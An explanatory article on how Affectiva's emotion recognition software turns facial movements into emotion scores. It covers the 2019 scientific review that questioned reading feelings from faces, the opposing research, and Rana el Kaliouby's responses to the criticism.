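# Scientific criticism of facial emotion recognition and Rana el Kaliouby's responses

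## How Affectiva's software turned faces into emotion scores

Emotion recognition software assigns emotion labels or scores to people based on their faces, voices or other signals. Affectiva, a spin-off of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was among the first companies to sell it. Affectiva called its products "Emotion AI" and sold them first to advertisers, who wanted to know how viewers reacted to a commercial, and later to the car industry for monitoring drivers. In 2019, a review by five scientists, led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, found that faces do not reliably show what people feel. The same year, the AI Now Institute, a research group co-founded by Kate Crawford, called for a ban on using such software in important decisions about people's lives. Rana el Kaliouby, then Affectiva's chief executive, accepted some of this criticism and disputed the rest.

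El Kaliouby is a computer scientist born in Cairo. As a student she read *Affective Computing*, in which the MIT professor Rosalind Picard argued that computers need emotional as well as cognitive intelligence, and she went to Cambridge for a doctorate on getting computers to recognise facial expressions. The two women met in 2004 and then worked together at the MIT Media Lab on a system to help autistic people read the emotions of others (Hackford, 2020, *Reading Your Face*). According to *Software that detects how you feel*, a 2019 episode of the podcast Should This Exist?, el Kaliouby kept a log of other uses that companies suggested for the system, and when it reached twenty entries she and Picard started Affectiva, in 2009 or 2010 (accounts differ). Picard left in 2013. Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of eye-tracking systems, bought the company for $73.5 million (Smart Eye, 2021). El Kaliouby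 is now an investor and the managing partner of Blue Tulip Ventures, and she hosts the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, according to Masters of Scale's *Dr. Rana el Kaliouby*.

### The theory and the coding system

Affectiva's software rests on two pieces of work by the psychologist Paul Ekman, and it is easy to run them together.

Basic emotion theory is the view that a few emotions each have a characteristic facial expression shared by all cultures. In *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding*, the computer scientist Jonathan Gratch writes that the early form of the theory treated emotional state, expression and reported feeling as so tightly linked that they act as "a single circuit", and anyone who observes one can infer the others. If that were right, a good enough camera would be sufficient to identify a person's emotions. Affectiva adopted the theory. Its blog post *The emotion behind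 facial expressions* cites Ekman's research as proof that the core expressions are inherent and that people everywhere recognise them.

The Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman published with Wallace Friesen in 1978, is a catalogue of visible facial movements and makes no such claim. Each movement, called an action unit, has a number. Furrowing the brow is 4, and pulling up the lip corners, which most people would call a smile, is 12. A trained coder watching a video records which units are present, such as 1, 2 and 17, without having to judge what the person feels. Many psychologists who reject basic emotion theory still find the coding system useful.

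Friesen and Ekman's unpublished 1983 manuscript EMFACS (the Emotional Facial Action Coding System) defines the combinations of action units that go with each emotion. Affectiva based its emotion scores on EMFACS, which brought basic emotion theory into the product.

### From pixels to a score

*AFFDEX SDK* (McDuff, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2016), a technical paper el Kaliouby co-wrote, describes the process in four steps. The software first finds a face in the image and locates 34 landmarks on it. It then converts the region around the landmarks into a numerical description of edges and textures. Classifiers use this description to score each of 14 facial actions from 0 to 100. Finally, the software combines these scores to rate seven emotions, also from 0 to 100: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and contempt.

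Six years later, the company had replaced most of the software's components but kept the same overall method. *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes two neural networks that detect 20 action units directly from a small image of the face. The software smooths the results over neighbouring frames and subtracts a baseline computed from earlier frames, because glasses or a hand on the chin can otherwise look like a movement. It also applies a threshold to keep false alarms low.

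The emotion step is simpler than the phrase "deep learning" might suggest. For the seven basic emotions, the software does not learn from examples of people having them. It adds up action unit scores with weights that the engineers took from EMFACS, including negative weights for movements that point the other way. Bishay and colleagues give anger as their example. If *a* is the score for an action unit and *w* the size of its weight, the sum before normalisation looks roughly like this:

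anger = *w*₄*a*₄ + *w*₁₅*a*₁₅ + *w*₂₄*a*₂₄ − *w*₁*a*₁ − *w*₂*a*₂ − *w*₁₂*a*₁₂

A furrowed brow (4), lowered lip corners (15) and pressed lips (24) raise the score. Raised brows (1 and 2) and a smile (12) lower it. When all seven emotions are absent, the software reports a neutral face. The validation study *Measuring facial mimicry* criticizes Affectiva for not disclosing exactly how the algorithm works. Without that information, outsiders cannot check the calculations in detail.

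The classifiers learned from videos in which people had marked facial movements. McDuff, Kodra and colleagues (2017) report in *A large-scale analysis of sex differences in facial expressions*, another paper that el Kaliouby co-wrote, that 20 trained coders labelled the videos for one version, with three coders to each frame. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.74 for smiles and 0.54 for the inner brow raise. The 2022 version drew on about 55,000 coded videos of people in more than 90 countries watching advertisements. In an interview the year after the review, Science Focus' *Rana el Kaliouby on teaching computers to read our emotions*, el Kaliouby put the number of coders at about 50 and added that the company sometimes also asked people what they had felt. The action unit labels, however, record only what trained coders could see.

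Affectiva later added two states that EMFACS does not cover, sentimentality and confusion, using a different method. For confusion, the company's ad testers picked 19 confusing advertisements and 21 that were not confusing. The engineers then searched 7,200 videos of viewers for combinations of action units that appeared more often during the confusing ads. They classed each video by the ad being shown, not by whether the viewer was confused. They found six combinations, any one of which now triggers the confusion score. Some of Affectiva's partners had been using the brow furrow alone as a sign of confusion, but Bishay and colleagues found that in the new software it barely distinguished the two groups of ads, scoring 53 where 50 is chance. The six combinations together scored 86, though apparently on the same ads used to find them.

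### Two inferences

An emotion score involves two inferences, one from pixels to a facial movement and one from that movement to a feeling. Most of the dispute over Affectiva depends on the distinction between them.

Anyone can check the inference from pixels to a facial movement by showing the frame to another coder. In Affectiva's own tests, the software made this inference fairly well. The usual measure is the probability that a frame with the movement scores higher than a frame without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Bishay and colleagues report an average of 0.88 across the 20 action units, with 0.97 for the smile and 0.71 for the jaw drop. The average was only 0.71 for people aged 65 and over, compared with at least 0.84 in every younger group. This is a real weakness, but it is an ordinary engineering problem that more coded video of older faces would probably reduce.

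More coded video would not improve the inference from a movement to a feeling, because the labels do not record feelings. El Kaliouby told Science Focus that there is "very little controversy" about the facial movements, but that a person who smiles "may or may not be happy". Telling which requires considering the context, the person, how the expression unfolds over time, and perhaps gestures and voice as well. She did not think anybody had "cracked it yet". She already held this view before the critics arrived. The 2017 paper on sex differences noted that researchers were still debating how felt emotions relate to facial displays, while pointing to stronger evidence that faces show whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant.

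The product still inferred emotions from facial movements. A fixed formula turned the movements into "joy" or "anger" frame by frame, with no information about what the person was doing or looking at. Affectiva's *Emotion AI 101* (2017) explained the software's accuracy to customers with figures for expressions such as smiles and brow furrows. Those figures measure how well the software detects a smile, not how often the smiling person is happy.

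### "100% joy"

In the 2019 podcast episode, host Caterina Fake tested Affectiva's iPhone app on a famous 2017 BBC clip. An expert is discussing Korea by video link from his home when his small daughter dances in behind him, followed by a baby in a walker and then the children's mother, who takes them both out. During the interruption, the man reaches back and gently pushes his daughter away. Fake thought he looked as if he might be grimacing, but the app displayed 100% joy.

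The number cannot be a 100% probability that the man felt joy. To produce that probability, Affectiva would have had to compare its joy scores with what people felt and adjust them to fit, but the formula from EMFACS involves no such comparison.

In Affectiva's documentation, a score of 100 means "expression fully present", so the score reaches its maximum when the facial expression does, whatever the person feels. Fake instead took the percentages as the relative amount of each emotion, but that reading fails too. When she ran the app on the 2015 Miss Universe final, it displayed 100% joy for Miss Colombia at the moment the host wrongly announced that she had won. The app had given the same score to a man fending off a toddler on live television, and it is hard to believe that he was exactly as happy as a woman who thought she had just become Miss Universe.

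That leaves a more modest reading, which some researchers who use the software have adopted. Kjærstad, Jørgensen and colleagues (2020), in *Eye gaze and facial displays of emotion during emotional film clips*, treat the score as the likelihood that a human assessor would give the face that label. Kovalchuk, Budini and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Relationship between Facial Mimicry and Empathy*, go further and use the emotion labels purely as summaries of facial movements. Gratch, too, concludes from Affectiva's documentation that the algorithm mimics what observers who don't know the context would say the face shows. On this reading, "100% joy" means that a stranger who saw only the man's face would very probably call it joyful.

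Even if that is true, it does not settle whether Fake was wrong about the grimace. The software may have mistaken a stretched mouth for a smile, which would be an error in detecting the movement. Or the man may have smiled because he was mortified. El Kaliouby says in the same episode that there are hundreds of types of smile, including an embarrassed one, and that a smile that narrows the eyes is usually a true smile of enjoyment. The 2016 version of the software could not have applied that test because its 14 actions did not include the cheek raiser, the movement that bunches up the skin around the eyes. A later release added it. However, a catalogue of smiles published by iMotions, Affectiva's sister company, includes one that follows a social misstep and combines the lip corner pull with the same raised cheeks.

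The choice of labels also affects the result. Fake was pleased that the app registered joy and not contempt, but contempt is not among the six emotions she lists the app as tracking. Neither is embarrassment, probably the first word that would occur to most people watching the clip, so the app has to label an embarrassed face as something else. Fake supplied the context herself when she described the result as joy "at his daughter's charming transgression", since the app had no information about a daughter.

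### What Affectiva sold, and to whom

Investors backed Affectiva for its use in market research, not autism. Procter & Gamble was an early partner and, by Hackford's account, took Affectiva into 19 countries. In a typical test, consenting participants watch advertisements at home with their webcams on. The software scores every frame and pools the results into a moment-by-moment record of the audience's reactions. The appeal is mostly scale. For the 2017 study of sex differences, 1,862 people watched ten advertisements each, and the researchers estimated that coding the recordings by hand would have taken about 2,000 hours. By 2021 Affectiva claimed 28 percent of the Fortune Global 500 as users.

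Advertising is also the setting where inferring feelings from facial movements needs to be least accurate, because the customer knows what everyone was watching and doesn't need to be right about any single viewer. Gratch discusses a large study, supported by Affectiva, in which facial reactions predicted whether people liked an advertisement and, somewhat less well, whether they meant to buy the product. The models worked best when they also used the type of product and the country, and only 17 percent of frames showed any expression. Gratch concludes that such a method can support predictions based on a panel of viewers but not predictions about one person.

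Other customers used the software without those advantages. Klein (2017) reports in *The Emotional Face of Machine Learning* that Affectiva sold a software kit and a cloud service to developers of everything from games to medical devices. What the person in front of the camera was doing then depended on the app. Affectiva later moved into cars, where much of the work concerns drowsiness and distraction. The signs el Kaliouby mentions are a changed blink rate and a bobbing head, which the software can detect without naming an emotion. But Smart Eye's *Welcome to the World of Affectiva's Emotion Sensing AI* (2025) also advertises more than 20 facial expression classifiers and nine emotional states, and suggests that a carmaker might want to know whether the driver is "angry or surprised" and whether the passengers are enjoying the ride. Because a car has only one driver, the driver's scores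 cannot be averaged over a panel.

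## What the 2019 review found, and how other scientists answered

The Association for Psychological Science, a society of research psychologists, commissioned the review from five scientists with different theoretical views. They did not know whether they could reach a consensus, according to a Verge article excerpted on the association's *Members in the Media* page. After two years, all five signed the same conclusions. The range of views mattered because Barrett, of Northeastern University, was a long-standing critic of basic emotion theory and was the association's president when the review came out. Two of her co-authors, Ralph Adolphs and Seth Pollak, had published studies that took the standard expressions for granted, and the review lists those studies among its examples of the mistake. The other two were Stacy Marsella, who works on virtual humans, and Aleix Martinez, who works on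 software that detects facial movements.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) tested the belief that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have a characteristic facial expression from which an observer can read the emotion. They call this the common view and name Affectiva among the companies that claimed to have automated it. The common view is cruder than present-day basic emotion theory, which lets expressions vary around a typical pattern. The researchers wanted to know whether the evidence could support the ways companies, courts and security agencies were using the common view, and they declined to judge Ekman's theory itself.

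### The tests

Inferring that a frowning person is sad requires knowing how likely people are to be sad when they frown, but most experiments measure how likely they are to frown when they are sad. Barrett and colleagues therefore asked for evidence of reliability, specificity and generalizability. Reliability is how often people who feel an emotion make the expected expression. Specificity is how far an expression occurs with that emotion rather than with others or with none. Generalizability is how far the link between the two holds across cultures, situations and people.

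For reliability and specificity, Barrett and her colleagues counted rates of 70 to 90 percent as strong evidence, 40 to 69 percent as moderate and 20 to 39 percent as weak. They adapted these thresholds from a 1999 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner. Keltner is a leading scientist on the other side of the dispute, so Barrett did not choose the thresholds to favor her own position.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* puts the number of published findings they went through at more than 1,000. They did not pool these into a single calculation. They grouped the studies by participants and method and rated each group, with results that include the following:

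| Evidence | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous expressions, adults in developed countries | Weak | Unknown |
| Spontaneous expressions, adults in remote societies | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spontaneous expressions, infants and toddlers | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Observers in developed countries choosing a label from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Observers in developed countries using their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |
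| Observers in remote societies using their own words (since 2008) | Unsupported | Unsupported |

They also named a fourth condition, validity, which requires that the person really be in the emotional state in question. Hardly any studies address it, because nobody has an objective measure of emotion. The skin's electrical conductance, for example, can rise, fall or stay the same when a person is angry. Researchers have to ask people what they feel or assume that a certain film clip makes them afraid, which limits the evidence on both sides.

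### What faces do during an emotion

The main figures come from a 2018 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, who combined 131 results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11 to 35 percent. Where researchers had measured intensity, the correlation between expression and emotion averaged 0.31, which means that one accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. In an earlier version of the analysis, the expected expression appeared more often than chance for every emotion except fear.

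Barrett most likely based the number she gave the press on the 22 percent average. She told The Washington Post, in an article that the Daily Herald also ran, that people make the expected expression "about 20 to 30 percent of the time". The Association for Psychological Science quotes her as saying that angry people scowl approximately 25 percent of the time.

The field studies in the review give little support to the objection that film clips in a laboratory produce only mild emotions and that stronger feelings would show. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled with raised cheeks, the kind of smile that el Kaliouby and many psychologists associate with real enjoyment. Interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

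Affectiva's formula comes from EMFACS, and Barrett and colleagues question some of the evidence from studies that used that system. They cite a 2008 survey of the literature in which all 9 studies that used EMFACS reported support for the expected movements, while only 5 of 14 studies that used the full Facial Action Coding System found some or all of them. They suspect that coders looking for "happiness" find it more readily than coders who score one movement at a time. Affectiva's software scores the movements separately, so it should avoid that bias, but part of the evidence linking the EMFACS combinations to felt emotion may come from coders who saw what they expected.

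Most studies of spontaneous expression never counted how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so Barrett and colleagues could not calculate an overall figure for specificity. They had only examples of specificity failing, such as people producing the raised-cheek smile on request when they were not happy.

The evidence for generalizability was even weaker. The review found no studies that measured the spontaneous expressions of people in small, remote societies during emotional events. Almost all the famous cross-cultural experiments tested how people label faces.

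### Why a scowl is weak evidence of anger

The missing figures for specificity matter more than they might seem to, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people scowl in 30 percent of their angry moments and in 10 percent of their other moments, and that they are angry 10 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 moments, 100 are angry and 30 of those include a scowl. The other 900 include 90 scowls. So 30 of the 120 scowls come from anger:

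P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.03 / 0.12 = 25%

(The match with Barrett's 25 percent is a coincidence. Hers is the share of angry moments with a scowl, and this is the share of scowls with anger.)

The scowl is informative here because it raises the probability of anger from 10 to 25 percent. But software that reported anger at every scowl would be wrong three times out of four, even if it detected scowls perfectly.

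If people in the invented example scowled in 60 percent of angry moments instead of 30, the chance that a scowl meant anger would rise only to 40 percent. If they kept to 30 percent but scowled in just 2 percent of other moments, it would rise to about 63 percent. Improving specificity helps more because moments without anger are so much more numerous. Context also matters. At a complaints desk where half of all moments are angry, a scowl would mean anger 75 percent of the time at the original scowling rates.

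### Why observers agree with one another

Much of the evidence cited for universal expressions comes from a different kind of experiment, in which researchers photograph people posing a scowl or a gasp and ask observers which emotion they see. The people posing don't need to feel the emotion. In a 2002 meta-analysis of 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants, Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady found that observers gave the expected answer 72 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the emotion, when the poser came from their own culture, and 58 to 88 percent of the time when the poser came from another culture.

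All but four of those studies used forced choice, in which the observer must pick an answer from a short list. Barrett (2022), in *Context Reconsidered*, points out that an observer who thinks a scowling man is confused or has a stomach ache cannot say so. If the list offers only anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, the observer will probably settle for anger, and the researcher will record a correct response.

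Forced choice inflates agreement in other ways too. In some versions, the observer hears a story about someone who is angry and chooses between a scowl and a smile. An observer who could only tell pleasant faces from unpleasant ones would score 100 percent. Observers also work by elimination, favouring words they have not used yet, and they learn the intended pairings over the trials. Barrett and colleagues cite an experiment in which the method appeared to support emotions and matching expressions that the researchers had invented.

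Observers agree less when they describe faces in their own words. In a 2018 study by Ramprakash Srinivasan and Martinez, speakers of several languages gave the expected label, or a synonym, to the six standard faces only about 25 to 49 percent of the time. That is still far more often than random guessing would produce, so forced choice does not account for all of the agreement.

*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports that both methods gave little support to universality among the Hadza, who live in Tanzania. When participants described the faces in their own words, 65 percent called the scowl angry, but they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. When they chose a photograph to match a story, they did better than chance only if the alternatives differed in pleasantness. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed gasp, supposedly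 the universal face of fear, as a threat to attack.

Even perfect agreement among the observers would not show that they had correctly identified what the posers felt, because the posers were mostly not feeling the emotion they posed.

### What the review does not claim

Barrett and colleagues accept that facial movements carry some information about emotion. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and infants' faces, together with their cries and body movements, consistently signal distress and interest. But Barrett and colleagues reject confident inference from the face alone. They suggest that combining many weak signals, such as posture, voice, gaze and bodily changes, might identify emotions well, particularly if researchers studied each person across many situations.

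Barrett explains the variation with her theory of constructed emotion. On this account, the brain produces an instance of anger by using concepts learned from the person's culture to make sense of more general feelings, such as unpleasantness and agitation. It has no built-in anger programme that moves the face in a set way. Because the anger is fitted to the situation, one angry person may scowl while another smiles or goes blank. Barrett goes further in *Context Reconsidered*, arguing that a facial movement has emotional meaning only in combination with everything around it. Her example is a photograph in which Serena Williams seems to be screaming in terror. It was taken just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

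Someone can reject this theory and still accept the review. The 22 percent figure describes what faces did, whatever the brain was doing.

### The case for universal expressions

Ekman could cite his 2016 survey of scientists who had written peer-reviewed articles on emotion. Of the 149 who answered, 80 percent saw compelling evidence for universal signals of emotion in the face or voice. But the survey had no questions about how much expressions vary, which is the subject of the later dispute.

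Paul Ekman's best-known evidence comes from the Fore of Papua New Guinea, whom he studied when they had little contact with the West. He filmed some of them showing how their faces would look if various stories happened to them, then played the videos to American students. Choosing from a list of six emotions, the students identified happiness 73 percent of the time, sadness 68, anger 51 and disgust 46, but did poorly on surprise and fear. Those results are hard to explain if expressions are purely local conventions, although the Fore were posing and the list limited the students' answers.

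Ekman responded to the criticism of forced choice in 1994. He argued that faces did not evolve to represent words, and that asking people to name expressions freely has its own problems. Researchers have no agreed way to decide which answers count as synonyms, and emotion words are hard to translate. Low agreement might therefore reflect the difficulty of finding a word. This is a good reason not to read too much into free labelling, but it does not make the forced-choice figures more reliable, and it does not apply to studies of how people's faces move when they feel an emotion.

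Basic emotion theorists explain those studies differently. They argue that people learn display rules, social norms about when to hide or exaggerate a feeling, so the natural expression may be there but not show. Infants cannot yet follow such rules, so they offer a partial test. When researchers held down the arms of one-year-olds to make them angry, 24 percent produced the anger expression and 54 percent produced the movements of surprise. The result is not decisive, because one-year-olds cannot say whether they were angry. The explanation makes little difference for emotion recognition software, because a camera cannot record an expression that a person has suppressed.

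The two sides are partly answering different questions. Every culture could share the same angry scowl, yet people everywhere might scowl only a quarter of the times they were angry. The evidence of universality would then be sound, but it would not justify inferring anger from one face. Keltner himself wrote with Daniel Cordaro in 2017 that no set of facial movements corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion.

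### A larger map of emotions

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Keltner made the more ambitious reply in an article published alongside the review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they agree that six facial expressions cannot capture emotional life. They propose a broader classification of more than 20 emotions that people express through face, voice and body together. It would count an embarrassed smile as an expression in its own right, whereas the six-expression scheme would have scored it as a failed expression of happiness. If they are right, some of the low reliability the review found comes from looking for too few expressions.

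In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to score faces in more than six million internet videos for 16 expressions. They found that these expressions occurred in similar contexts around the world. The study was far larger than any in the older literature, and its videos showed people outside the laboratory.

In Pocket's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, Barrett objects to the training labels. Human raters looked at facial movements and named an emotion, so the software learned what observers would say about a face. Affectiva's scores have the same limit. Barrett's objection does not refute the whole result, since the regular link between certain faces and certain occasions still needs an explanation. But no one can tell what a particular wedding guest feels just from knowing which expressions are common at weddings.

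Brooks, Keltner, Cowen and others extended this work in a 2024 study, *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*. They found that 21 of 28 kinds of expression had closely similar meanings in six countries. By then Cowen ran Hume AI, which sells emotion-measuring software, so he had a commercial stake in the answer. The study again concerns what expressions mean to people who see them.

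Researchers also dispute the number of emotions on the map. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* describes how Cowen and Keltner arrived at their many varieties of emotional experience. They began with 34 emotion categories drawn from earlier theories, collected 2,185 short videos to evoke them, and had viewers report their feelings by choosing among the same 34. Barrett and others have suggested that the statistical method tends to recover the categories the researchers put in. This objection resembles the complaint about forced choice, although these viewers had a longer list to choose from.

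### Actors and self-reports

In 2021 Barrett and other researchers tried to test the standard expressions more fairly. Earlier posing studies had used brief prompts, such as a cousin's death, which encourage stereotyped poses. Their paper, *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, used photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. One group rated which of 13 emotions each scenario would evoke, and coders recorded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise showed even moderate reliability and specificity.

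Actors are trained to communicate, so their faces may differ from those of people who are simply feeling something. *The impact of acting training on emotion recognition and expression*, a systematic review, describes one experiment in which actors' posed expressions were more intense than those of non-actors. Fear did comparatively well in the actors' photographs but worst in the 2017 analysis of spontaneous expressions, which suggests that the wide-eyed gasp is partly a convention for showing fear to an audience.

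The best evidence for the other side comes from *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which compared 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan with their own reports of what they felt. It found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished one emotional experience from another. Because the study used people's own reports instead of observers' judgments, it answers Barrett's complaint about labels. Its findings are also hard to reconcile with the idea that faces reveal only whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. With so many videos, however, the study could detect even a weak link between face and feeling. The 12 dimensions show how many kinds of feeling leave some trace on the face, but they don't measure how often someone could correctly infer a feeling from a single face.

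## El Kaliouby's answer to the science, and how well it holds

In July 2019, el Kaliouby told The Washington Post, in a story that also ran in the Daily Herald as *'Emotion detection' AI is a $20B industry*, that she welcomed the review's findings and had been working on the same problems since her doctorate. She called the "naive mapping" of faces to emotions, common in universities and in her own industry, "quite dangerous" because it gives wrong results. She compared the industry's ability to that of a toddler, who understands simple states but has neither the language nor the senses for complex ones. She added that customers were part of the problem because they often asked only for Ekman's six emotions. In another article on the review, which the Brazilian trade paper Meio & Mensagem reposted, she said of emotion recognition, "Is it a solved problem? It's not at all."

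On 15 August she interviewed Barrett for Affectiva's *The Human-Centric AI Podcast*. Affectiva advertised the episode as covering Barrett's paper and "how Affectiva is a leader in mapping contextual variability". Within about a month, the company was presenting Barrett's main point as one of its own strengths.

Her later statements went further. In April 2020, in The Brainfluence Podcast's *Girl Decoded with Rana el Kaliouby*, she praised Ekman's coding system but called his six emotions a "very simplistic view" of what faces communicate, and said Affectiva had gone beyond them. The same year, she admitted to Science Focus that nobody had "cracked" the step from a smile to a feeling. In 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Rana el Kaliouby*, Fridman asked her about Barrett. She agreed with "a lot of Lisa's criticisms" and said that even as a doctoral student she had rejected a one-to-one mapping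 between expressions and emotions. A furrowed brow, she said, could mean anger, confusion or constipation. She said Affectiva was "not in the business" of identifying anyone's true emotional state and only wanted to measure what the face was showing.

Affectiva was less accommodating than el Kaliouby. In *Face Value*, a blog post that names Barrett, the company argues that scientists are far from a consensus and that most of its work concerns individual facial movements, not the six "classic" emotions. On another page, it says the criticisms "are not relevant to the technology used by Affectiva". That is hard to reconcile with el Kaliouby's agreement with many of them, although the page is mainly about market research, where the company's case is strongest.

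Between them, el Kaliouby and Affectiva rely on four defences: the software measures expressions, not feelings; context and other signals can supply information the face doesn't; results come from whole audiences; and more diverse data will fix the cultural gaps.

### Expressions, not feelings

Rosalind Picard, el Kaliouby's co-founder, has long made the same distinction. The New Scientist article *Emotion-detecting AIs are here* quotes a 1995 paper in which she proposed to measure "observable functions" of emotional states rather than the states themselves. More recently, she told IEEE EMBS, a society for engineers in medicine and biology, "We are not detecting your feelings or your conscious experience." She said her group measures several signals in a specific context and states the limitations.

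The distinction is sound, but Affectiva's product blurs it. In the year of the Fridman interview, Bishay and colleagues said the new version of the software could "recognize basic emotions" and two new "emotional states". If the company only wanted to report what the face was showing, it could have stopped at the scores for smiles and furrowed brows, which the software already computes. Calling a smile "joy" only adds an interpretation. Gratch notes that Affectiva promised to tell customers "how your customers and viewers feel", while its documentation described something much closer to el Kaliouby's modest claim.

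El Kaliouby's own language also moves back and forth. When she explained to Science Focus how her software differs from facial recognition, she said that Affectiva doesn't care who people are and wants to know "How are you feeling?" In the New Scientist article she describes her dream as "a mind-reading machine", which a customer could understandably mistake for a description of the product.

She also often says that most communication is nonverbal. She told Science Focus that words carry only 10 percent of the signal about our emotional and mental states, and that face, gestures and voice share the rest almost equally. With Fridman, she extended the claim to how people communicate in general. In Masters of Scale's *Humanize AI before it dehumanizes us*, a talk at the South by Southwest festival, apparently in 2026, she said communication is 7 percent words and 93 percent nonverbal.

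Those last figures almost certainly come from the psychologist Albert Mehrabian, who published two small experiments in 1967 on how listeners judge a speaker's attitude. In one, people heard single words such as "dear", "maybe" and "terrible" in tones that did or did not fit them, and the tone swayed their judgments much more than the word. In the other, they heard "maybe" while looking at a photograph of a face, and the face counted for about one and a half times as much as the tone. Mehrabian combined the results into a formula for how much a speaker seems to like someone: 7 percent words, 38 percent voice and 55 percent face. He has since said that the formula applies only when people are talking about their feelings or attitudes.

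A person who hears one word in a clashing tone has little besides the tone to go on, so the experiments cannot show that words account for 7 percent of what people communicate in ordinary conversation. Neither experiment tested gestures, and both measured how listeners judged the attitudes of speakers who were acting. The claim is therefore no evidence that feelings can be read from faces, yet it makes a camera pointed at a face sound far more powerful than el Kaliouby's answer to Fridman supports.

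### How well the software labels expressions

If Affectiva sells measurements of expressions, their accuracy matters. They are fairly accurate for deliberate expressions. *A Comparison of the Affectiva iMotions Facial Expression Analysis Software With EMG* reports an experiment in which people imitated happy and angry faces while electrodes recorded electrical activity in the muscles that pull up the lip corners and draw the brows together. Affectiva's scores rose and fell with that activity.

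Affectiva's software had more trouble with posed photographs. In *Facial Expression Analysis with AFFDEX and FACET*, Stöckli and colleagues found that an early version correctly identified 73 percent of standard pictures of posed emotions, compared with 97 percent for Facet, a rival product. They then recorded the faces of 110 people looking at emotional pictures. According to *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, by Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), both programs were barely better than chance at telling from these spontaneous reactions whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant.

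That second result is awkward for Affectiva, because faces are supposed to show pleasantness best. But the software may not be at fault, since no program can detect an expression if someone's face doesn't move in response to an unpleasant photograph.

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) ran the broadest independent test, *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, one of which was Affectiva's. The classifiers and fourteen volunteers labelled 467 videos of people posing the six basic emotions and 470 of students reacting to film and television scenes. The classifiers got between 48 and 62 percent right, and the volunteers about 72 percent. The two best classifiers came close to the volunteers on posed faces, but accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous ones.

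Even the spontaneous half of this test measured agreement about how faces looked. The makers of the video collection had decided which emotion each student showed, and nobody had checked their labels. The collection also had 196 clips of happiness and only 3 of anger, so the test provides almost no evidence about spontaneous anger, one of the emotions that worry critics most.

These products are now old, and Affectiva has since rebuilt its software. Research models have improved considerably on photographs from the internet. POSTER++, which Jiawei Mao and colleagues published in 2023, matched the given emotion label on 92 percent of the images in one standard collection, RAF-DB, and on 67 percent in another, AffectNet. The lower score may be due as much to the labels as to the model, since two annotators who labelled the same AffectNet images agreed only about 61 percent of the time. The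 labels in both collections again record only what viewers saw in the faces.

*Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models* (2021) compared three commercial services on a dozen image collections and found that they performed quite similarly. The comparison is incomplete because Microsoft withdrew its emotion service in June 2022, when the researchers had results for only seven of the collections.

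Researchers cite old accuracy figures in settings very different from the original tests. *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that used Affectiva's software on live participants, and justifies the choice by citing Stöckli's study for an accuracy above 90 percent on joy. That figure applies to distinct, intense expressions, whereas people deciding whether to cooperate may produce much fainter ones.

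### Context and extra signals

El Kaliouby's main remedy is to give the software more information. She gave Fridman the example of a drowsy driver. Because the person is known to be driving, the software can treat a nodding head and closed eyes as signs of sleep. But drowsiness is an easy case, because closing the eyes is part of falling asleep, while a person can be angry without scowling.

Context can affect the probability of an emotion more than the face does, as the invented example in the previous section showed. A scowl meant anger 25 percent of the time in general, but 75 percent of the time at a complaints desk where half of all moments are angry. Knowing that the person is at the desk raises the probability of anger from 10 to 50 percent before anyone looks at the face, and the scowl adds the remaining 25 points. In terms of odds, the desk multiplies the odds of anger by nine, while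 the scowl always multiplies them by three, because it is three times as common in angry moments as in other moments.

A second signal can help. Suppose a raised voice is also three times as common in angry moments. Suppose too that among angry people, those who scowl are no more likely to raise their voices than those who don't, and that the same is true among people who are not angry.

| Setting | Before seeing the face | After a scowl | After a scowl and a raised voice |
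|---|---|---|---|
| Any moment | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Complaints desk | 50% | 75% | 90% |

So the defence works in principle, but in practice signals overlap, and two that usually occur together provide little more evidence than one. The scowling rates would also vary with the situation. Customers squinting at the small print on a receipt would scowl more without being angry, which would make each scowl weaker evidence of anger.

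People rely on context in much the same way. Gratch reports a study of competitive games in which the situation predicted players' guesses about their opponents' emotions better than the opponents' expressions did. Ronak Kosti and colleagues, who built a collection of photographs called EMOTIC in 2017, found that a program also labelled people's emotions better when it analysed the whole scene as well as the person, but the answers counted as correct were again the impressions of people looking at the photographs. The New Scientist article cites a review by Margaret Lech and colleagues in which voice-based systems identified emotions correctly about 60 percent of the time on average.

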